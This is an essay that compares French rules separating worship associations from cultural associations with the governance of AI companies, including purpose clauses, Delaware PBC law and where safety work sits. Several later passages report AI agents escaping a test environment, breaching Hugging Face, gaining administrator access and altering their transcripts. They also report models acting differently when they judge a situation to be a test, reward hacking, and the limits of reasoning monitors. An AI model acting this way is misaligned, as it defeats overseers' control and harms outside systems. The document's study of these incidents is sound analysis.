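Suppose a congregation has both associations and rents one building for €50,000 a year. The worship association receives €150,000 in gifts and spends €130,000, leaving a surplus of €20,000. The cultural association receives €90,000 in city grants for a library and music classes, €40,000 in donations for food aid, and €60,000 from its bookshop. The shop makes a profit of €8,000, and the other activities break even. Worship takes up 60 per cent of the floor space. A caretaker who earns €30,000 spends three days a week on the prayer hall and two on the rest.

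| Payment | Lawful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000 from a collection for food aid, paid straight to the cultural association | Yes | The money never enters the worship association's accounts |
| The same €5,000, if the worship association banks it first and passes it on | No | The worship association may spend its income only on worship |
| €20,000 from the worship association to another congregation's worship association | Yes | Both have the same purpose |
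| €20,000 from the worship association to the library or food aid | No | The recipient has a different purpose |
| €8,000 from the bookshop to the worship association | Possibly | The cultural association's statutes must allow it |
| €10,000 of the city grant towards the minister's salary | No | Public grants may not support worship |
| Rent of €30,000 from the worship association and €20,000 from the cultural association | Yes | Each pays for its own space |
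| All €50,000 of the rent from the worship association | No | It would be giving the cultural association €20,000 |
| Caretaker's pay of €18,000 and €12,000 | Yes | The shares match the days worked |
| All €30,000 of the caretaker's pay from the worship association | No | It would be giving the cultural association €12,000 |

The answers on rent and pay are inferences from the spending rule. If the cultural association paid all the rent, it would be giving the worship association €30,000. That might be lawful on the same terms as the bookshop's €8,000, as long as none of the money came from the city.

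The bookshop's €60,000 in sales is below the tax threshold and makes up just under a third of the cultural association's income. If sales rose to €85,000, the association would have to pay business taxes on the shop. Even if sales stayed the same, losing the city's €90,000 would mean that the shop provided €60,000 of the association's remaining €100,000, and officials might well conclude that trade had become its main activity. The split makes that conclusion more likely, because the €150,000 given for worship no longer counts as part of the same association's income.

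If the congregation had kept everything in one mixed association, it could have spent the €20,000 surplus on the library or the food aid, but its donors would have lost their tax relief on gifts for worship. At 66 per cent, the relief on €150,000 of gifts is worth up to €99,000 a year. That gives a group of this size a strong reason to run two associations, even though each needs its own treasurer.

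### The argument over the barrier

The Machelon commission, which wanted to loosen this barrier, objected that gifts could not leave the worship association even when the congregation had a more urgent use for them elsewhere. It also feared that the complicated pairs of associations religious leaders set up, often at the state's own suggestion, made it harder to see who was paying for what.

The commission proposed to partly lift the barrier by letting worship associations give money to charitable associations and to those that the state recognises as serving the public. Donors receive tax relief because they are giving to worship. If the association could pass their gifts to any body it liked, the state would end up subsidising purposes for which Parliament had granted no relief. The commission therefore chose recipients whose donors already had the same tax advantages. It admitted that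 this would still leave out some religious work, such as foreign missions. In the longer term, most of its members wanted a new form of official recognition that would let religious bodies move money among associations with the same aims.

The tax argument is convincing for a bookshop but much weaker for food aid. A donor who gives directly to a qualifying food charity gets tax relief anyway, so the state loses little if the money passes through the worship association first, and banning the transfer mainly creates paperwork. A simple ban is still easier to check, because an inspector who sees a payment to a cultural association doesn't have to investigate whether the recipient qualifies.

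### What stays joined

The official guides disagree about whether the two associations should share leaders. In 2016 the Ministère de l'Intérieur called for strictly separate officers. The Grande Mosquée de Paris advised the opposite in 2022. It said that sharing leaders was perfectly legal and that unified leadership was essential, because two bodies run by different people would inevitably grow apart. It suggested holding the two associations' meetings one after the other, and perhaps having the secretary of one serve as treasurer of the other. In 2023 FORIF took a middle position, allowing shared boards but favouring separate treasurers.

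FORIF's advice about the treasurer addresses a weakness in the transfer rules. When the same people act for both landlord and tenant, they can set the rent too high or too low and so move money between the associations without recording a transfer. They can do the same by misstating how many hours the caretaker works for each association. A prefect who asks for the accounts will see the amounts but may not know how many hours anyone worked. A second treasurer has some reason to object, although one who belongs to the same congregation may not object strongly.

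The two associations can share a building, an imam and a doctrine. The transfer rules protect the worship association's funds, the only ones that carry tax advantages. They do not limit what the cultural association teaches or how large its bookshop may become, and they give the worship association no vote on either. An AI developer that adopted only this part of the French system could protect money already set aside for safety work, but its safety body would have no power to stop the business from releasing a dangerous model.

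## What the charters of AI companies commit them to

If a safety body can protect only its own budget, the company's directors still decide which models to release. The company's purpose clause, the sentence in its charter that states what the company is for, determines what they may consider. An exclusive clause allows only one purpose, as Article 19 does for a worship association. A balancing clause requires directors to weigh a stated purpose against other interests, including the shareholders' financial interests. A priority clause requires them to consider one purpose alone, but only when they decide certain matters. Anthropic has a balancing clause, and OpenAI Group has both a balancing clause and a priority clause for safety and security.

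### One decision under each clause

Suppose a company has finished a model that will earn $300 million a month. Its testers have found signs, but no proof, that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they want three more months to investigate and fix the problem. The delay would cost $900 million. Assume releasing the model now carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster, which would cost the shareholders $50 billion and everyone else $200 billion.

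In an ordinary company, directors may consider other people's interests only as a means of serving the shareholders, a rule Delaware's business court restated in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P* (Cook, 2026). The delay saves the shareholders an expected $500 million and costs them $900 million, so on these numbers the directors should release the model. In practice they could probably delay it anyway, because courts seldom second-guess a business decision made in good faith, and directors could argue that the estimate undervalued the company's reputation. But they would need a reason of that kind, and could not openly give up shareholders' money to protect strangers.

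Under a balancing clause, the directors may also count the harm to everyone else. If w is the weight they give to a dollar of that harm, compared with a dollar of the shareholders' money, then delay is better (in billions of dollars) when

0.01 × 50 + w × 0.01 × 200 > 0.9, which means w > 0.2.

Directors who give outsiders' interests more than a fifth of the weight they give shareholders' would wait, and the others would release the model. No board really calculates like this, but the example shows how much the clause leaves to directors' judgment. Delaware law does not set the weight w, so either decision would normally be lawful.

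A priority clause for safety bars the directors from counting the $900 million when they decide whether to delay. A 1 per cent chance of disaster then justifies the delay, unless waiting would harm the purpose, for instance by keeping a useful medical tool from patients. The directors may still count the money when they set the model's price.

An exclusive-purpose clause would keep the $900 million out of every decision, but it would also rule out most of what the company does. A body whose only purpose was to prevent harm from AI could hardly have built a model to sell. Someone else would own the model, and the body could delay it only if a contract or a law gave it that power.

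### Delaware's duty to balance

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware PBCs. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, its legal charter. The benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than the shareholders as such. It may be artistic, educational, scientific or religious. Directors must balance this benefit with the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects.

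A public benefit corporation (PBC) can do more than pursue the benefit it names, because the Delaware Code also lets its certificate cover any lawful activity. A PBC formed to promote religion could therefore run a bookshop, a restaurant and a hotel. A PBC can also change how it pursues its benefit. For example, one that provides nutritious meals need not amend its certificate to start providing them in another way, according to the legal publisher Practical Law (2020).

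The statute gives directors broad protection, and they owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. When a decision involves balancing, directors satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if they are informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The balancing duty does not make directors interested merely because they own shares in the company, so a director with a large holding could vote for the early release and still be protected.

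At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement of its objectives, the standards it uses to measure them, the relevant facts and an assessment of its success. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. Publication and outside certification are optional.

Cook's ruling of July 2026 tested the protection for directors (summarised in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026). MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, urgently needed cash to meet a condition of its loans. Two funds that were already lenders and shareholders offered new money on terms that would let them convert about $109 million of debt into shares. The final price was $2.25 a share, against $15.50 in a funding round nearly four years earlier, and the funds' stake would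 rise from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Holders of more than half the shares asked for a vote and did not get one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal.

Other shareholders sued, and later argued that nothing showed the committee had balanced anything. Cook dismissed the case. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price, but Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because it would conflict with balancing. Cook left open whether a court could still review their balancing for reasonableness. The shareholders lost because their complaint dealt only with the price. The directors did not have to prove that they had balanced all three interests. Even under a stricter standard of review, the shareholders would have had to allege that the directors failed to inform themselves about all three.

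In the example, a board that read the test results and released the model would therefore be almost as safe from shareholder lawsuits as one that delayed it. This inference needs some caution because the MPower case concerned a financing, and the shareholders had conceded that the directors were independent and not grossly negligent.

### Anthropic's clause

Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026 describes the company's public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's "long-term benefit". Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, has the same wording. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found that the earliest version, in the 2021 certificate, promised responsible development "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The phrase "technological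 improvement" could have supported a director who wanted an early release. The newer wording probably helps a director who wants to delay a model, because three months of lost income look small over the long term.

In both versions, Anthropic's purpose is to develop AI, and safety is covered only by the requirement to do so responsibly. The clause does not require the company to stop selling models, and it would be hard to argue that it requires the company to delay any particular one. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes PBC status as giving the board "legal latitude", which is accurate because the board may put safety before income but has no clear duty to do so.

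Anthropic also chooses how to measure its own success. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, has two headings on AI safety and three on democracy and global stability, prosperity, and the sharing of AI's benefits. The company could count an early release of a useful model as progress on prosperity. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has a lot of freedom in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, and wonders whether competition from less restricted Chinese models will lead American companies to relax their safeguards. Anthropic has also pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, but a donation does not affect what its directors may do about a release.

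### OpenAI's mission, safety rule and Charter

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) to complete its reorganisation, and agreed in it that OpenAI Group would have the same mission as the nonprofit.

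The memorandum also describes a priority clause in OpenAI Group's certificate that requires directors to decide safety and security issues by the mission alone, without weighing "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also covers decisions of the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release even when the model has passed the company's risk thresholds. That power suits the example, where the testers have a doubt but no proof. OpenAI Group's directors would have to disregard the shareholders' $900 million, whereas Anthropic's could weigh it.

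However, the clause gives priority to the mission, which is not the same as safety. A director who believed that the model would help scientists cure diseases, or that a less careful rival would soon release a similar one, could vote for release without thinking about money. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which announced the same rule, describes the nonprofit's original mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. If the mission is read that way, an early release would be harder to defend. The California memorandum refers to the mission wording in the nonprofit's certificate but does not repeat it.

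Directors might also consider money because the mission depends on it. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Staying there costs billions of dollars. The rule prevents directors from considering shareholders' returns, but a director could argue that OpenAI's ability to pay for computing is part of the mission.

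Courts have also not tested whether a certificate can set aside part of the statutory duty. The PBC statute requires directors to balance three interests and makes no exception for safety. The memorandum relies on a more general section of Delaware law, which lets a certificate alter how the board runs the company. A shareholder might argue that the duty to balance prevails, but after the MPower ruling they would have difficulty winning against directors who had delayed a model in good faith.

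In its Charter, which despite the name is not the company's legal charter, OpenAI also promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would then have to consider whether to keep selling competing models. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI, and the company left the details to case-by-case agreements.

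OpenAI's promise to help a rival has doubtful legal force. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter, described there as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the use of those principles among OpenAI's commitments. Neither document repeats the promise. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the new principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 leave it out, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* noted their stronger emphasis on economic benefits. The new principles do not cancel the duty to publish the Charter, so a director could probably cite either the Charter or the new principles.

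### How the clauses have changed

American nonprofits describe their mission in a yearly tax return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024.

| Year | Wording or change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Aimed to advance "digital intelligence", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to help the world build safe AI |
| 2018 | Dropped the wish to share plans and capabilities openly |
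| 2020 | Shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Aimed to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself |
| 2022 | Added the word "safely" to the phrase about benefiting humanity |
| 2024 | Kept only the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" and that every earlier tax return had included it. In the texts that Willison collected, the word first appears in 2022, although the earlier versions all mention safe AI. Removing the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" may be more significant. That phrase was the closest OpenAI came to disclaiming a commercial motive, and it was still there in 2023, four years after the company added a for-profit subsidiary.

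However, the nonprofit's purpose clause is in its certificate of incorporation, not its tax return. The tax authority can compare the description in the return with what the nonprofit does, but directors are bound by the certificate, and the 2025 reorganisation kept the mission there. The edits to the return are therefore better evidence of how OpenAI saw itself than of its directors' duties. OpenAI Group now needs the OpenAI Foundation's written approval to change the mission in its own certificate.

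xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, gave up its clause altogether. Elon Musk set it up in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a form similar to Delaware's PBC. Its purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, which reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report. The company had ended this status by 9 May 2024, according to the Nevada records that TipRanks' *Elon Musk's xAI secretly changed its public benefit corporation status* describes. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* picked up the story from the broadcaster CNBC the following year.

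xAI did not restore the status when it merged with Musk's social network, X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced in February 2026 that it had acquired xAI, as Berg (2026), in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, reported. SpaceX listed its shares in June, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and the AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

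xAI lost little by giving up its benefit corporation status, because benefit corporations pay tax like any other company. A French worship association that widened its purpose could lose its donors' tax relief. Delaware used to make it harder to drop the status. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) included a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers, which the current statute lacks. A Delaware benefit corporation can now drop its status the same way it makes other major amendments, unless its certificate provides otherwise.

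### The *société à mission*

France has a commercial form of its own, the *société à mission* (company with a mission), created by the PACTE law of May 2019. A company can use the title if its statutes set out a reason for being and one or more social and environmental objectives. It must also have a mission committee that includes at least one employee and whose only job is to monitor those objectives and report each year to the shareholders' meeting. Companies with fewer than 50 employees can appoint one person instead. An independent body checks, usually at least every two years, whether the company is meeting its objectives. If it is not, a court can order the company to stop using the title.

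The committee and the outside check go further than Delaware's statute, but neither can stop a decision. In the example, the mission committee could criticise the early release in its annual report, perhaps months later. The outside body would judge the company against objectives the company wrote itself. The early release would fit an objective of making AI widely useful, but not one of delaying any model with an unresolved weapons risk.

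The food group Danone became a *société à mission* in 2020. In March 2021, under pressure from investors, its board removed the chief executive who had championed the change, but Danone kept the status. The status can therefore survive a dispute over profits without protecting the people who introduced it. It is unclear whether any French developer of large AI models has adopted it.

### Commerce inside the purpose

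The central difference from a worship association is that none of these clauses forbids commercial activity. A worship association steps outside its purpose if it opens a bookshop, but OpenAI and Anthropic can sell access to a model to pursue theirs. Taylor (2025) made this argument as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, saying that the more the business succeeds, the more the OpenAI Foundation's shares are worth and the more it can spend on philanthropy.

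The closest thing to an exclusive purpose at either company is the Foundation's tax status. American law exempts a charity from tax only if it operates exclusively for charitable, scientific, educational or similar purposes, though the tax rules allow an insubstantial amount of other activity, much as French law allows accessory activities. But these purposes are far broader than safety. Taylor announced that the Foundation's first $25 billion would go to health and to technical work on making society resilient to AI. The restriction also applies only to the Foundation, so OpenAI Group remains free to trade.

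An AI company may not need an exclusive clause. A priority clause keeps shareholders' financial interests out of the decisions where they could do the most harm, and still lets the company earn enough to pay for its research. For a single release decision, OpenAI's rule probably protects better than the French one, because a worship association has no say over its sister association's bookshop. But OpenAI's rule applies only once somebody has classified the decision as a safety matter, and a board that cuts three months of testing might call it a scheduling decision. The French rule is easier to apply because a tax inspector can recognise a bookshop.

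## Whether safety work can be defined as narrowly as worship

Nobody has settled where safety work begins and ends, so a board can call a cut in testing a scheduling decision. Worship is easier for French officials to identify because anyone can watch a service. A safety body would need to pass something like France's 1997 test for worship associations. Outsiders would have to be able to recognise its work, and the body would have to be able to do only that work, apart from minor side activities.

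### Where the companies put safety research

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a separate entity for the public good, and both keep their safety research outside it. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which announced the company's charitable fund in October, explains that Anthropic keeps research on safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) in the company because it has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". The fund is meant for purposes such as large donations or help for workers whose jobs AI threatens. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is itself a company.

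Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, gave a similar account during the Musk v. Altman trial in 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by staff of two advocacy groups, quotes the testimony. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. In his account, the PBC was "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety", and the nonprofit made grants. The campaigners object that this leaves out the nonprofit's duty to oversee safety through its committee. Their objection is fair, but they accept that the nonprofit is not set up to do the research.

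French law usually assigns activities that are only partly worship to the cultural association, leaving the worship association with worship alone. Both companies sort their activities in much the same way, but when an AI company applies this rule, safety research goes to the business and the separate body is left with philanthropy.

According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technical development and commerce. If they are right, nearly every product serves safety, and a rule limiting the company to safety would exclude almost nothing. The French accessory test would block this argument because selling Claude, even if it helps the research, is not a minor activity.

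### Six kinds of safety work

**Training from human feedback** shapes how a model answers. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that score well. If raters prefer a refusal over a bomb recipe and a clear explanation over a muddled one, both preferences feed into the same score. The same training run therefore benefits both the public and the paying customer, and an accountant could not say what share of it was safety. This training has to be done on the newest model because it changes that model. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes one team that trains Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest and also works on the ideal persona for the product.

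**Interpretability research** is more varied. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that turns activations into text. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately, so the descriptions tend to become more informative. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output.

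Some of this research does not need the newest models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released versions of their tool for open models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. In a study that a university could have done, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used such models and found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it.

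But interpretability research is moving closer to daily operations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic says the team now favours work likely to help within 6 to 18 months over a complete account of how models function. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although the team does not think them reliable enough to be the main defence. The team changed its priorities partly because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability was probably easier to separate from the business when it had less practical use.

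Safety work also has buyers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, sells a product called Silico in versions for language models, life sciences and robotics. A method that helps researchers understand why a model deceives its users may also help a business understand why the model makes mistakes in routine work such as processing invoices.

**Dangerous-capability tests** measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach its critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. That finding required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards. The tests have to be run on the newest model,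 since testing an older one would not show what the new one can do.

Testing does not change the model, so it improves the product less directly than training does. It mainly benefits outsiders, and Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page names decision-makers in national security, policy and industry as the audience for its testers' evidence. But a frightening test result can also advertise the model, and a model that can find unknown flaws is valuable to anyone who wants to repair their own software. The same team has launched a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source programs.

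**Production monitoring** means watching a model while people use it and raising an alarm when something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, did not run on those tests. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the blogger Henry (2026) quotes OpenAI's later estimate that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The agents had also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, so a working monitor would have protected OpenAI as well as Hugging Face.

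Customers benefit from monitoring too. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes monitors that detect when an agent gets a high score by cheating. A customer who pays for an agent to repair a program does not want it to fake the test results. A monitor also has to run on whatever model is in use, often on customers' private data, which a company would be reluctant to send to another organisation.

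**Misuse filters** screen requests and answers for dangerous content, such as instructions for making weapons. They mainly protect the public. They make the product worse when they block a biologist's legitimate question, but a company may be unable to sell a very capable model without them. The developer has to run the filters, but outsiders can attack them to find gaps. Hundreds of people have taken part in an Anthropic programme that offers rewards for finding serious ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding gaps as all those participants together. So a company may take back even the testing that outsiders can do if it can do it better itself.

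**The decision to delay a release** is an exercise of power and needs no laboratory. It protects people outside the company, while the company loses income and its customers wait. It always concerns a new model, but improves that model only if the developer uses the time to fix something. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain. A body outside the business can therefore make this decision, at least occasionally, if it has the authority and receives the test results.

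### How far safety and capability overlap

Much of this sorting depends on whether researchers can measure safety separately from a model's general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first broad attempt to test this. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined them into one capability score, weighting the tests to separate the models as much as possible. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark (a standard test of some safety property). They calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from 100 per cent for identical rankings to minus 100 per cent for opposite ones.

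| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists tricks that people use to get forbidden answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply agree with the user | −66.8% |
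| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by building a bigger model and present the higher scores as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing".

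A regulator deciding whether work on calibration is safety work could get either answer, depending on the measure used. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy because it also rewards being right. A measure that isolates the calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent.

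Ren and colleagues also noticed that people often treat research as safety research because a safety team published it. A legal definition could not rely on who published the work, since a company could reclassify a project by moving its staff to another team.

Later work supports parts of this study and complicates others. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using two knowledge tests to measure capability. More capable models did better at ordinary tasks, with a correlation of 0.60 (where 1 is perfect agreement). They did somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), but this correlation weakened to −0.16 in an expanded panel of 40 models. Capability had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks at first, but a modest positive one (0.34) in the larger panel. The exact figures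 are therefore unstable. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety depending on who had made them, which matters more for a definition of safety. Developers seem to do something besides raising capability that affects safety, although the study cannot show what.

Two other papers support the same conclusion. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites the MASK benchmark, on which honesty does not rise with capability, unlike the avoidance of misconceptions in the table. It also finds that behaviours such as honesty and resistance to manipulation tend to occur together, which suggests that alignment may be one measurable trait. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds a precaution for experiments that retrain a model and then test it for bad behaviour. If the model's average capability falls by more than 5 percentage points while misalignment rises, its benchmark flags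 the result, because a less competent model can look misaligned.

However, the tests that Wang and colleagues examined do not all measure one thing. Three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently, and a fourth calculation shows how easily a score can mislead. The R-Judge benchmark asks a model to say whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets a headline score of

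2π / (1 + π), which is 0.690 when π = 0.527.

That score beat five of the 21 models with valid results, though all five distinguished between safe and unsafe records. A congregation would have to hold services every week to fake worship, but a safety body whose legal status depended on a score of this kind could keep that status by giving the same answer every time.

These correlations compare safety with capability, while the French split separates a purpose from commerce. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated negatively with capability in 2024, so by the standard of Ren and colleagues it was clearly distinct from general progress, but a bank would still pay for it. So even a perfect scientific test of safety would not identify work without commercial value.

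### Outside bodies that already do this work

Several organisations do safety work without selling models, and they are the best evidence that at least some of it can be separated from commerce. METR is a nonprofit, funded largely by donations, that studies what AI agents can do and how they behave. The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded government body. Both test models that other people built and write up the results, so they can be recognised by what they do, as a worship association can.

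Their access to models varies widely. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Henry recounts that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and could not question the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use that model either. The transcripts were imperfect evidence because the agents had looked for ways to alter them. METR found small alterations in roughly 7 per cent of those it evaluated.

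The British institute had deeper access to one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and deliberately connected it to the internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In three separate incidents, Claude models reached real computer systems because another outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. Moving the tests to a separate body therefore creates its own risks, because that body must contain a dangerous model as securely as the developer would.

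OpenAI has since made some outside access more regular. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes an arrangement in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes a secure place to work on site, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and rules on publication. Outside assessors can still have commercial interests. Goodfire is independent of OpenAI, but it has products to sell, and a favourable assessment might help it sell them.

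Researchers can also do useful work without special access. Ren and colleagues were mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Wang and colleagues were independent researchers who accessed the models they studied through the same interfaces as paying customers.

Defenders of Anthropic's arrangement could reply that all these bodies study safety and none of them makes a model safe. That is largely true, since an evaluator can report that a filter fails, but the developer has to repair it. The outside bodies also need developers' invitations to do their most valuable work. A law or a contract could give them a right of access, so this dependence is easier to fix than their inability to repair models.

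### OpenAI's unpublished boundary

OpenAI already legally separates safety from other matters, because its directors must consider only the mission when deciding "safety and security" matters. But as of September 2026 the company had not publicly described how it interprets those words, according to Not For Private Gain. The committee's right to approve decisions depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published either. Outsiders therefore cannot check which decisions count as safety and security matters. A French congregation, by contrast, can read the statute, the 1997 opinion and a guide that classifies Ramadan meals.

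The weeks before the Hugging Face breach show how much the definition of safety work can matter. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test the agents were taking, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The campaigners regard choices of this kind as safety and security decisions, but an engineer might have seen the last one as a server repair. Whether the committee had a claim to review that choice depended on whether it was a safety decision or ordinary engineering. It is not publicly known whether the committee played any part.

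A published definition would at least let the attorneys general compare what OpenAI did with what it had said it would do, though it would not settle every case. Staff could not realistically refer every server fault to a board committee.

### What a separate body could take on

The six activities do not divide neatly into safety and business, but parts of most of them could move.

| Activity | What a separate body could do | What the developer would have to keep |
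|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Publish methods and criticise results | The training |
| Interpretability research | Study open models, and audit new ones if it can see their internals | Tools built into its monitors |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Most of the testing before release | Quick checks during training |
| Production monitoring | Check that the monitors run and work | Running them |
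| Misuse filters | Attack them to find gaps | Building and running them |
| Decision to delay a release | Decide, if a contract or law gives it the power | Carrying out the decision |

Dangerous-capability testing is the kind of safety work most like worship. It has a visible form, since a tester gives a model a set of tasks and records the results, and it recurs with each new model. An inspector could confirm that the tests took place without being able to judge how good they were. Training from human feedback is the least like worship, because the safety work is also the work of making the product.

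Much would depend on the wording of the purpose clause. A body whose purpose was "to make AI safe" could train models, sell them and argue, as Anthropic's founders do, that the sales were necessary. It could not do this if its purpose was "to test AI models made by others for their capacity to cause serious harm, and to report the results". The narrower clause describes an activity rather than an outcome, which is also how French law treats worship.

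Side activities would then be fairly easy to classify. Secure computers and the training of testers would be part of the work itself, as a church building and the training of ministers are for a worship association. An occasional course for government officials could count as accessory. Selling monitoring software to companies would not count, even if the software came directly from the tests, because the body would soon have customers among the firms it was testing.

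Such a clause would cover only part of safety work. A developer that used it to move its testers out would still train the model, run the monitors and maintain the filters itself, and those are the activities that prevent harm day to day. The clause also would not cover the decision to delay a release unless it expressly added that power.

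## Who controls the body that holds the purpose

A charter can give a safety body the power to delay a release, but the people who run the body decide whether to use it. If the company can choose and dismiss those people, it can usually get the decision it wants without changing the charter.

Control over an organisation consists of five powers, which different people can hold: to appoint its leaders, to remove them, to veto particular decisions (such as a release), to provide or withhold its funding, and to control what information it receives. A safety body needs some of these powers over the company, and it loses its independence if the company holds too many of them over the body.

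Separate accounts provide none of the five. If an AI company puts $100 million into a bank account that only its safety body can draw on, the chief executive can still replace the head of that body, release a model over its objections, refuse to add money the following year, and withhold the test results.

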